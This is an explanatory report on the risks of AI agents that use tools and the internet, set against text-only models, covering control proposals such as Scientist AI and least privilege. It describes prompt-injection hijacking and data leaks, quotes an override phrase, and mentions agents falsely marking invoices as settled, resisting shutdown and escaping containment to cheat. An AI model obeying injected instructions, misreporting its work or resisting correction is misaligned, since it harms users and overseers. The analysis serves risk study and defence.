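# Risks from AI systems that use the internet and act on their own, compared with static models

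## What separates a connected agent from a static model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. When these models first reached the public, most people used them as chatbots. They typed a question, read the answer and decided what to do with it. Developers have since connected the same models to web browsers, email accounts, code interpreters and payment services, and let them take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The connected version is usually called an AI agent.

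A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent acts directly, so its failures can cause harm with no opportunity for a person to intervene, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would not grant AI systems autonomy, some would grant it within limits that ordinary software enforces, and some rely mainly on training the model itself.

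A static model is one that its provider deploys to answer only in text. It has no tools or network access, and it can act only through a person who uses its output. An agent is a model that works towards a goal in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through tools and reading the results. A tool is a function the model can call to read from, compute on or change something outside itself.

Both definitions describe how a model is deployed. The same trained model can run in a plain chat window in one product and work through a company's inbox in another. The two categories also overlap, since many products that people call chatbots already search the web.

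### The agent loop

Suppose a small firm asks an assistant to deal with an invoice from its paper supplier. If the assistant is an agent, the work proceeds roughly like this:

1. The user's request reaches the model, together with standing instructions from the operator (the business that set the agent up) and a description of every available tool.
2. The model produces text. This may be an ordinary reply, or it may be a request in a fixed format to call a tool, for instance to search the inbox for the supplier's name.
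3. The harness carries out the request, if the agent's permissions allow it. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, holds memory and executes tool calls. The model cannot open an inbox by itself.
4. The harness adds the result, here the supplier's email and its attachment, to the context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next output.
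5. The model runs again on the longer context. It may ask for the purchase order, put a question to the user, or report that the job is finished.

The loop ends when the model stops asking for tools or when the harness reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024), describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model only fills in the content. An invoice workflow, for example, might always extract the total, compare it with the order and forward both to the accounts team. An engineer can list everything such a workflow will do, but can list only the tools an agent has, not the order in which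 it will use them or for what purpose.

The agent receives the supplier's email and the user's request as text in the same context. Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that its user or operator did not write, such as a web page, an email or a file. A prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in that content to make the agent follow them instead of its user's.

Every tool call also passes through the harness, so the harness is a natural place to set limits. Under the rule of least privilege, an operator gives a program only the access its current task needs. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain a program's effects. An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's consent before acting.

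### Frozen weights and growing memory

In machine learning, "static" can also describe a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers deploy most agents with fixed weights, as they do chatbots, because continual retraining is costly and complicated, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). Agents therefore don't usually differ from chatbots by continuing to learn.

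An agent can still improve, because the harness can save text and feed it back to the model later. The Memento-Skills system keeps a library of "skills", which are folders of instructions and code, and after a failed attempt it rewrites the skill that seems most responsible. Without any change to the weights, it beat a static baseline by 13.7 percentage points on GAIA and 20.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of hard questions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) contains a similar result for Mistral Large. With an external memory of verdicts and corrections, the model's success rate on a single try was 2.6 times that of a baseline that only retrieved documents.

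*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) directly compares memory with retraining. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, was given 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. It succeeded 28.8% of the time when nothing carried over between tasks. Replaying its own past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, and also updating its weights, by reinforcement learning on the outcomes, raised it to 51.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from memory, although this result comes from one small model, and some recent systems do update their weights while in use.

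Most agents differ from static models in having tools, memory and permission to act. These differences matter for testing because a developer who evaluates a model's weights before release has not seen the notes that a firm's invoice agent will have accumulated six months later.

### Degrees of agency

Since the line between the two is blurred, researchers have tried to say what makes a system more or less of an agent. The most useful early attempt is by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They declined to give a yes-or-no definition and named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

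- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal that operators or designers give it without their spelling out how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
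- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the user no longer specifies which papers are relevant and may no longer be able to. Similarly, a clerk who asks a chatbot to add up the four lines of an invoice has specified nearly everything, but telling an agent to "sort out the paper supplier" leaves the agent to decide which emails count, whether the price is right and when to pay.

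Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but their actions affect only the product they are making, so on this account they are autonomous but have no agency. Chan and colleagues also insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system.

Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives a different breakdown in *How are AI agents used?* (2026), tracing what an agent can do to its autonomy, goal complexity and action space. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without a person directing or approving its steps, and it depends on the system's configuration. Goal complexity is the ability to pursue high-level objectives by breaking them into parts and adapting the plan over time. It depends on the underlying model, its context and its memory.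 The action space is the set of things the agent can do in the world, which its tools and permissions determine. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also grades goal complexity by level, along with the generality of an agent's abilities.

Stein's division is useful because the firm can adjust each part separately, such as by keeping the same model and taking away its payment tool. Stein argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. For example, an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot itself move money.

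In practice the separation is less clean, as one of Stein's own examples shows. ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the password, or through a tool that runs code if it has an access token. An operator who removes the Drive tool therefore may not have cut off access to the Drive.

### What tools agents have

Stein sorts tools by direct impact and by generality. The impact categories are perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. On generality, narrow-purpose tools work in a constrained environment, such as one company's service, while general-purpose tools give access to an unconstrained one, such as the whole web. The examples below are Stein's.

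| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

This classification is adapted from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. NIST also distinguishes tools that can only read from those that can also write, and tools used in trusted environments from those used in untrusted ones. Both differences bear closely on risk.

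Stein then tried to measure which of these tools people use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, released in November 2024, for connecting agents to outside services. A developer wraps a service in a small program, called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can then call its tools. Many developers publish their servers, which makes them possible to count. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and used a language model to discard any that were not working servers with clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The same model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen human experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with these labels 81% of the time. To measure usage, Stein used monthly downloads from the two main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages.

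Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in these downloads rose from 27% to 65%, and among tools from registered companies it rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were for servers that could act in some way, for example by controlling a browser or running arbitrary code. Software development accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Servers that could execute payments were a small but fast-growing group. Stein counted 47 of them in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

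The direction of change is probably right, but the percentages are less certain. They rely on downloads, which show that a server was installed but not whether an agent ever called its tools. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a browser-control server with separate functions for clicking, typing and scrolling counts for more than a server with a single function. The sample leaves out private tools, remotely hosted servers and the connectors built into chat products, which tilts it towards developers trying things out. The starting figure is also uncertain, since the paper gives 27% but a chart in *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same study, gives 24%. The labels for generality are less reliable than those for action, since human experts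 agreed with them only 72% of the time.

About half of the published tools in the collection are for perception, or reading, and only 36% are for action. However, developers download the action tools more often.

None of this measures autonomy, because an agent may need human approval before it can use an action tool. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of people who deploy agents restricted them tightly, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a human intervened.

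### One invoice at four levels of access

The difference that access makes is easiest to see by holding the task constant.

A clerk using a text-only assistant pastes an invoice into a chat window and asks whether it looks right. The model may get the total wrong, or answer that the invoice is fine when the supplier's bank details have changed since last month. A fraudster may use the same model to write a convincing false invoice. The pasted invoice may also contain a hidden instruction that distorts the answer. All of these can cause real harm, but only after a person reads the output and acts on it, and that person could check the bank details before paying.

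If the assistant can read the firm's email and the web, it finds the invoice itself, compares it with earlier ones and looks up the supplier. Strangers can then put text in front of the model by sending an email, without the clerk ever seeing it. The assistant can also use the wrong supplier's records or an outdated page, and the clerk, who sees only the conclusion, is less likely to notice. Reading the web can also leak information. To fetch a page, the assistant sends out an address, and an attacker's instruction could make it include confidential details in that address. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a catalogue of the risks of agent products, lists the leaking of personal and confidential information to tools and other agents.

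When the assistant can send emails and make payments, subject to the clerk's approval, its mistakes can have consequences outside the conversation. As Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, "Tool use turns model mistakes into state changes." The agent may fill in a payment request with the wrong account number, or make a second payment because it missed the record of the first. *The Perils of Agency* calls these types of error function-calling hallucination and redundant action. Anyone who gains control of the agent also gains some of the firm's authority to pay. The clerk's approval guards against these risks only if the clerk sees what the payment really is and takes the time to check it. Filtering the model's text for objectionable content would not help much, since a payment to the wrong account contains nothing objectionable. *AI Agent Systems*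 (2026), a survey of the field, calls for stronger constraints on actions with side effects than on text.

Finally, the firm lets the assistant run unattended, with a memory, across all its suppliers, so nobody checks payments before they go out. Small error rates begin to matter because they compound over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a fifty-step task finishes without error about 61% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so the formula is pessimistic, but it explains why a model that seems dependable in conversation can be unreliable on a long task.

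Memory lets an error persist. A false bank account that enters the agent's notes in March will still be there in April, and the agent may treat it as established fact. Kasneci and Kasneci call such memory "silently authoritative". The agent may also choose its own method of reaching a goal. Told to clear all overdue invoices by the end of the month, it might mark the disputed ones as settled. This would be a misaligned action, meaning a harmful action that the agent chose itself, against what its user or operator wanted, with no attacker involved. The supplier may well be running an agent too, and thousands of other firms may be running the same model on the same task.

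### Four routes to harm

The harms in the invoice example arrive by four routes, and different safeguards bear on each.

Malicious users, such as fraudsters, deliberately direct an agent towards harm. A static model can give them text, but an agent can also carry out some of the work. The model's own protection is to refuse harmful requests.

When a third party hijacks an agent, the user is honest and someone else plants the instruction, usually by prompt injection. Refusing harmful requests is a weaker defence here because the planted instruction can look harmless. For example, whether an agent should forward the last ten invoices to a certain address depends on who wrote the request. Researchers measure this weakness by attacking an agent repeatedly and reporting the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

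An agent can make errors or take misaligned actions without an attacker. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not stop the agent from making the duplicate payment or marking the disputed invoice as settled, because hostile text causes neither.

Many agents can produce collective effects even when no single agent does anything remarkable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes errors that spread from one agent to the next, and agents that fail at the same time because they share a base model or a tool, though it found little evidence of either in deployed systems. Chan and colleagues make a related point about harms that build up slowly. In their example, which predates today's agents, a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States through decisions that would each have looked minor.

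Official and academic classifications divide these risks slightly differently. Stein groups malicious users and hijackers together under misuse. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, separates risks from hostile data, risks from insecure models (for example, a model whose training data someone has poisoned) and harmful actions that occur without any hostile input. A poisoned model is perhaps best seen as one that was hijacked before deployment. Keeping malicious users separate from hijackers is useful in practice because a hijacker works against the user, who can help stop the attack by withholding access or refusing an approval, whereas a malicious user would grant both.

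## The case for AI systems that do not act on their own

The simplest way to prevent an AI agent from paying the wrong supplier is to give no AI system the power to make payments. Supporters of this approach want AI systems to answer questions and let humans take any action, or at least to remain under human control at all times. The idea predates large language models, and its first advocates were thinking of quite different software.

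### Tools, oracles and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints one of his objections, that the institute neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

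According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas an agent carries the action out. Programmers can nearly always separate calculating an action from carrying it out, so he expected that even very advanced AI could run in "tool mode". Such a system might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation", since it had no instructions to get the option adopted.

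The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less confident about "oracles", AI systems confined to answering questions. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), lists several worries from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or make the world simpler so that its predictions come true more often. Operators might also misuse an oracle that is itself safe.

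Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the assumption that advanced AI would be a single goal-seeking mind. He expected many services, each doing a bounded job such as translation. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* puts his question as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?" Drexler did not deny that agents could be dangerous. In a later post, which *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated".

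Language models only partly fit Karnofsky's description. A chatbot does display its answer and stop. But Google's engineers wrote down the measure for ranking routes, whereas a chatbot's measure for ranking possible answers came from training on human writing and human approval. That measure may include how much an answer pleases the user.

### Risk that grows with control ceded

The best-known recent statement of this view is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, all at the AI company Hugging Face. It concerns products already on sale, and it divides systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. The invoice examples in the last column were added for this report.

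| Level | What the model determines | What people determine | With an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | Everything | Comments on a pasted invoice |
| Router | Which prewritten path the program takes | How each path works | Sorts invoices into "pay" and "query" |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What functions are run | Looks up a supplier it has identified |
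| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, and whether to continue | What functions exist | Handles the invoice from email to payment |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs its own payment program |

Their central claim is that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise". To support it, they collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents affect. They judged that autonomy magnifies the risks to flexibility, privacy, safety and security. For accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust and truthfulness, the underlying model creates some risk at every level of autonomy, and greater autonomy adds to it. For the other five values, including efficiency and equity, agents bring benefits as well as risks.

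"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" draws the line at the top level of autonomy for security reasons. Below that level, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can open breaches its developers never foresaw. The paper's historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

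Mitchell and colleagues prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people keep some control. They accept that these systems can be very useful, and they do not ask for a return to chatbots.

Mitchell and colleagues based this classification on reasoning. They did not count harms at each level, and a list of possible harms does not show how often they occur. The top level is also less clear-cut than the table suggests, because coding agents now routinely write and run new code, often in a sandbox. The fuller definition of full autonomy is running self-written code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent confined to its sandbox. On that reading, the important boundary is what the code can access, and the argument against full autonomy becomes an argument for enforcing constraints. Commercial caution has also declined since they wrote. In early 2025 they reported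 that companies were holding back agents able to make purchases on their own, but Stein found that published servers able to execute payments multiplied over the following year.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned against AI agents and proposed an alternative. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. It proposes keeping the intelligence, restricting the affordances and eliminating the goals.

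The case for AI systems that do not act on their own focuses on goals because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains resources. A capable agent may therefore resist being switched off even if nobody asked it to. Bengio and colleagues argue that both standard training methods can produce such goals. Imitating human text can reproduce human drives, including self-preservation, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outcomes, can favour seizing control of the reward. They don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, but appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for caution first when a risk is severe and its likelihood is unknown. Bengio returned to the subject in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), after agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks.

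Bengio set up the nonprofit LawZero to build their proposed system, Scientist AI, which has two components. A world model generates competing theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the system might return 0.05. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 turn out to be true. The system also keeps no memory between questions, to make it harder for a persistent plan to develop.

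Two features of training are meant to keep the model from acquiring goals. The first is contextualisation, which separates facts from claims. If a supplier's email gives a new bank account, the training data would record that someone wrote this and treat whether it is true as a separate question. LawZero expects contextualisation to make prompt injection less effective too, because "ignore all previous instructions" would be recorded as something somebody wrote.

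The other feature, consequence-invariance, means that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. LawZero illustrates the danger of such rewards with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast Brazil's results accurately. He could predict a defeat and then throw the match. The system may forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not favour one effect over another.

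Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents. Suppose an agent proposes to pay an invoice into a new account:

1. The guardrail generates plausible interpretations of the safety rule, such as "do not send money to anyone the firm does not owe".
2. It estimates the probability that the payment would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability exceeds a threshold that people have set, it blocks the payment.

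The guardrail can also check the system's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% probability that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so it withholds the figure. It compares the risk of answering with the chance of the same harm if it gives no answer, so it does not refuse merely because the harm might happen anyway.

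### What LawZero has produced

LawZero opened in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Its output so far is mainly theory. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gave a non-technical overview of the design in March 2026, and a formal safety argument followed in the summer. In late November LawZero's research page listed papers but no released system. One of the papers reports experiments on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but these do not test whether Scientist AI works. In July the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

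The safety argument is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the trained question-answering system a Predictor, and count it as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Their theorem is

*probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor* ≤ *C* × *R*

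Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, measured under the random distribution from which training starts. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

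Those numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require a Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which random variation would rarely produce. They argue that *C* is modest because training contains no signal that points towards harm. The strength of the theorem therefore depends on these two arguments. Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualisation must achieve, but do not supply a finished algorithm for it.

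The guarantee is also narrow. It covers misaligned goals inside one Predictor, but not honest errors, human misuse, prompt injection, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. LawZero's hope about injected instructions is therefore a hypothesis that the proof does not cover. The proof also does not cover the safety of an agent working behind the guardrail, although that may be the most valuable use. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

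### Gwern's objection

In a 2016 essay, Gwern accepts that agents can be dangerous but argues that confining AI to advice will not last, because people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools that only advise.

The economic reason to remove human checks begins with speed. If human checks take up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed by improving its software. As the software improves, the overseer accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, and the incentive to remove that person grows.

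The human overseer may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. The underlying reason for all this is that users want results, as when someone asks for directions in order to reach a destination.

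Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system must find the point on a line where "safe" changes to "unsafe", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs roughly a thousand labelled points if they are scattered at random. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the range of possible locations each time and finish in about ten questions. In simple cases like this one, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

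Gwern's larger example is AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, because it explored positions that were not in those games. Gwern also argues more generally that an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always choose not to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

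Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend using itself as an agent, because it is the most capable resource its owner has. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are building agents because doing so makes business sense and their users want them.

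### How little it takes to make an agent

AutoGPT showed that a single outside programmer could turn a model that returned only text into an agent without changing its weights. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about two weeks later a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, published AutoGPT, which ran the model in an agent loop with tools for tasks such as searching the web and writing files. By default the user had to approve each step, but a setting turned this off. AutoGPT often repeated itself without making progress, and it finished few ambitious tasks.

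Deploying a model as static does not ensure that it stays static, because anyone with programmatic access can add tools and a loop that runs it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that Scientist AI has the same weakness. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. They propose that the guardrail screen such questions, and say that laws and treaties would also be needed.

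### Replies to the objection

The economic half of Gwern's argument has held up well, since Stein's download figures show developers moving towards tools that act. But a forecast that people will build agents is not evidence that agents are safe. Someone who fears agents can accept the forecast and conclude that voluntary restraint is not enough. Bengio and colleagues conclude this and call for global coordination, which they think would be easier if a safer system could deliver many of the benefits of agents. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents.

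The speed argument also depends on the task. Gwern mentions an AI that predicts which chemical structures will make useful drugs, with doctors then running the trials. When a trial takes years, removing the hour in which a chemist reads the predictions saves almost no time. A static model is a sensible choice when a firm loses little by leaving the last step to a person. This is the case when another part of the work takes most of the time, when people can check an answer far more easily than they could find it, or when the decision is rare and hard to reverse, such as whether to drop the firm's largest supplier.

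Many of the "actions" in Gwern's essay, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, take place inside the computation or during training and do not require internet access. AlphaGo's self-play happened on a simulated board, and the finished network could have served as an adviser that only suggests moves. A developer can likewise train a model by reinforcement learning and deploy it only to answer in text.

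Bengio cannot fully use this reply, because his design forbids rewarding the Predictor for the real-world consequences of its answers. If such rewards are necessary for the highest levels of ability, Scientist AI will lag behind the agents it is supposed to check. That would be a serious problem, since Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks. The evidence on this is mixed. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed text, which suggests a system can learn a great deal without acting. But Gwern notes that GPT-3, trained only in this way, was already good at imitating agents, so training on ordinary text did not prevent agent-like behaviour.

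A guardrail avoids the delay of human approval, because software can check actions at machine speed. It is also useful in a world that has already adopted agents, unlike a policy of abstaining from them entirely.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the concern that if developers hold back agents while models get better at planning, whoever finally connects a model to tools will suddenly have a much more dangerous agent. The post therefore considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools. AutoGPT makes the premise plausible, but speeding up work on agents would bring forward the risks that people want more time to prepare for.

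### Harm through human readers

A static model can still cause harm, because its output affects the world through the people who read it, sometimes millions at once. Gwern's example is Waze, a navigation app that controls no vehicles but affects traffic through its directions. When every driver takes the route that looks fastest for them, everybody's journey can take longer. People in Los Angeles have often blamed such apps for this.

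Having a person decide whether to act on an AI system's answer gives real protection only if that person judges the answer. Gwern observes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check it, and that a summary can leave out the drawback that mattered. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time. For example, a clerk who has seen a chatbot approve two hundred invoices correctly will probably not check the next one very carefully.

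AI systems that do not act on their own can still cause harm. Mitchell and colleagues link humanlike conversation, which is possible even at the lowest of their five levels, to over-reliance, emotional entanglement and self-harm. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper cites sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users, which can validate vulnerable people's dangerous beliefs. Their 2025 paper lists ways to misuse even a Scientist AI, including weapon design and tailored election propaganda. An honest forecast can also change the outcome, for example when a predicted election result influences voters.

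A fair assessment compares the harm an agent does with the harm a static model would do in the same job. Removing a model's tools stops it from acting directly and gives a person a chance to intervene, but it does not improve the model's advice.

### Evidence that would settle more of the argument

The most useful test of Mitchell and colleagues' claim would run the same model on the same tasks, vary only its level of autonomy, and measure both the work completed and the harm done. The claim would be much stronger if harm rose steeply between supervised and unattended operation while the amount of useful work barely changed, and much weaker if ordinary access restrictions kept harm from rising as autonomy increased.

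No one can test the main promises of Scientist AI without a trained system. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the model closely matched questions, such as whether a claim is true and whether someone made it, to see if it separates the two. The system would also have to match ordinary models on hard predictions, and block harmful actions without blocking so many harmless ones that operators switch it off. If it consistently underestimated danger across related questions, that would be strong evidence against the design, because the safety argument depends on such errors being rare.

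Gwern's prediction can be checked against what firms do. Most deployers in the survey Stein cites still strictly limited what their agents could do on their own. If the share of firms with such limits falls and losses do not rise, the case for keeping people in control will look weaker, at least for everyday work. If firms that loosened their limits tighten them again after expensive failures, competition will have mattered less than Gwern expected.

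## The case for letting agents act, within enforced limits or with trustworthy models

Developers who build agents have already decided that autonomy is worth having. Almost all of them want both enforced limits and a well-trained model tested before release, so they mostly disagree about which safeguard has to hold when the other fails.

### An agent as software with privileges

Security engineers have long dealt with programs that might misbehave. They look at what a program can access and assume that it may one day misuse any of it. By this reasoning, an AI agent that handles invoices is dangerous because it can draw on the firm's bank account, and a badly written script with the same access would be dangerous too.

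Cosgrove (2026) says in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. The security company Mimecast similarly argues that agents act through the permissions and access of the people who deploy them. Its chief executive, Ranjan Singh, told IT Brief New Zealand that "90% of risk is still tied to users". Mimecast sells protection against that kind of risk, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but the point about access doesn't depend on it. In *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, also counts inherited access among the biggest risks, because many agents run with all the permissions of the employee using them.

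The remedy in Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) is to treat every agent as an account holder in its own right, with its own identity, narrow permissions and a preset list of tools. (Microsoft sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest here as well.)

Limits of this kind can cap a loss even if the model is completely unreliable. Suppose the bank lets the invoice agent pay only suppliers on a list that a person maintains, and no more than £2,000 a day. If someone reviews the payments every five working days, the agent can misspend at most £10,000 before anyone looks. That holds whether the cause is a model's error, a planted instruction or a misaligned action. Losses from read access are harder to cap, because a single email can leak the whole customer list.

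### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this way of thinking to AI in general. In their account, people fear losing control of AI because greater capability would give AI systems more power, and more power would lead to loss of control. They accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely, but would restrict the power that any system gets, so that greater capability does not bring more power. They write that people who expect superintelligence doubt this is possible and rely on alignment, which means training powerful systems not to act against human interests.

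Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of having a person approve every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the approver becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. They favour controls that fall between trusting the model and checking everything it does:

- Monitoring brings in a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour.
- Circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a preset threshold. The firm could freeze all payments after the third new payee in a day, for example.
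- Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state.
- Reversible actions give people time to undo a mistake, as a 24-hour hold on payments would.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model mainly because it often lacks the context to recognise harm. A phishing campaign involves reading public profiles, choosing targets and writing persuasive emails, and none of these steps is malicious in itself. A model asked to write one of the emails cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the plan exists only in the attacker's software. They conclude that the main defences belong in email filters, browsers and staff training. Giving the model more information about its user would help it judge intent, but it would also violate the principle of least privilege and give a hijacker more to steal.

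This argument is strongest for a static model that receives a single request. An agent running the whole campaign has far more of the plan in its context, although an attacker can still divide the work among several agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary adoption to weed out misaligned systems. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws, its owners would withdraw it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They also think careless companies often lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that social media was an exception, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. An agent's payment to the wrong account is easier to trace, as a car crash is, but many of its other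 effects will be harder to trace.

Official advice to organisations is close to this position. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, keep them to low-risk tasks, and apply strict privilege controls, continuous monitoring and human oversight within their existing security frameworks.

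### How limits fail

Operators often loosen limits themselves. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick to set up. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, they grant it broader permission to make changes than they intended and move on. In Okta's *AI agents are the new insider threat*, Instacart's security chief describes users who tire of permission requests and tell the agent to stop asking. Some tools have an automatic mode that skips the requests, which ISACA says removes the safety net for the sake of speed. Gwern's prediction that competition would push people out of the loop seems to be coming true partly through many small conveniences like these.

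Each of these sources uses its example to argue for managing permissions better. The examples also suggest that a limit lasts only as long as the people working under it are willing to put up with it.

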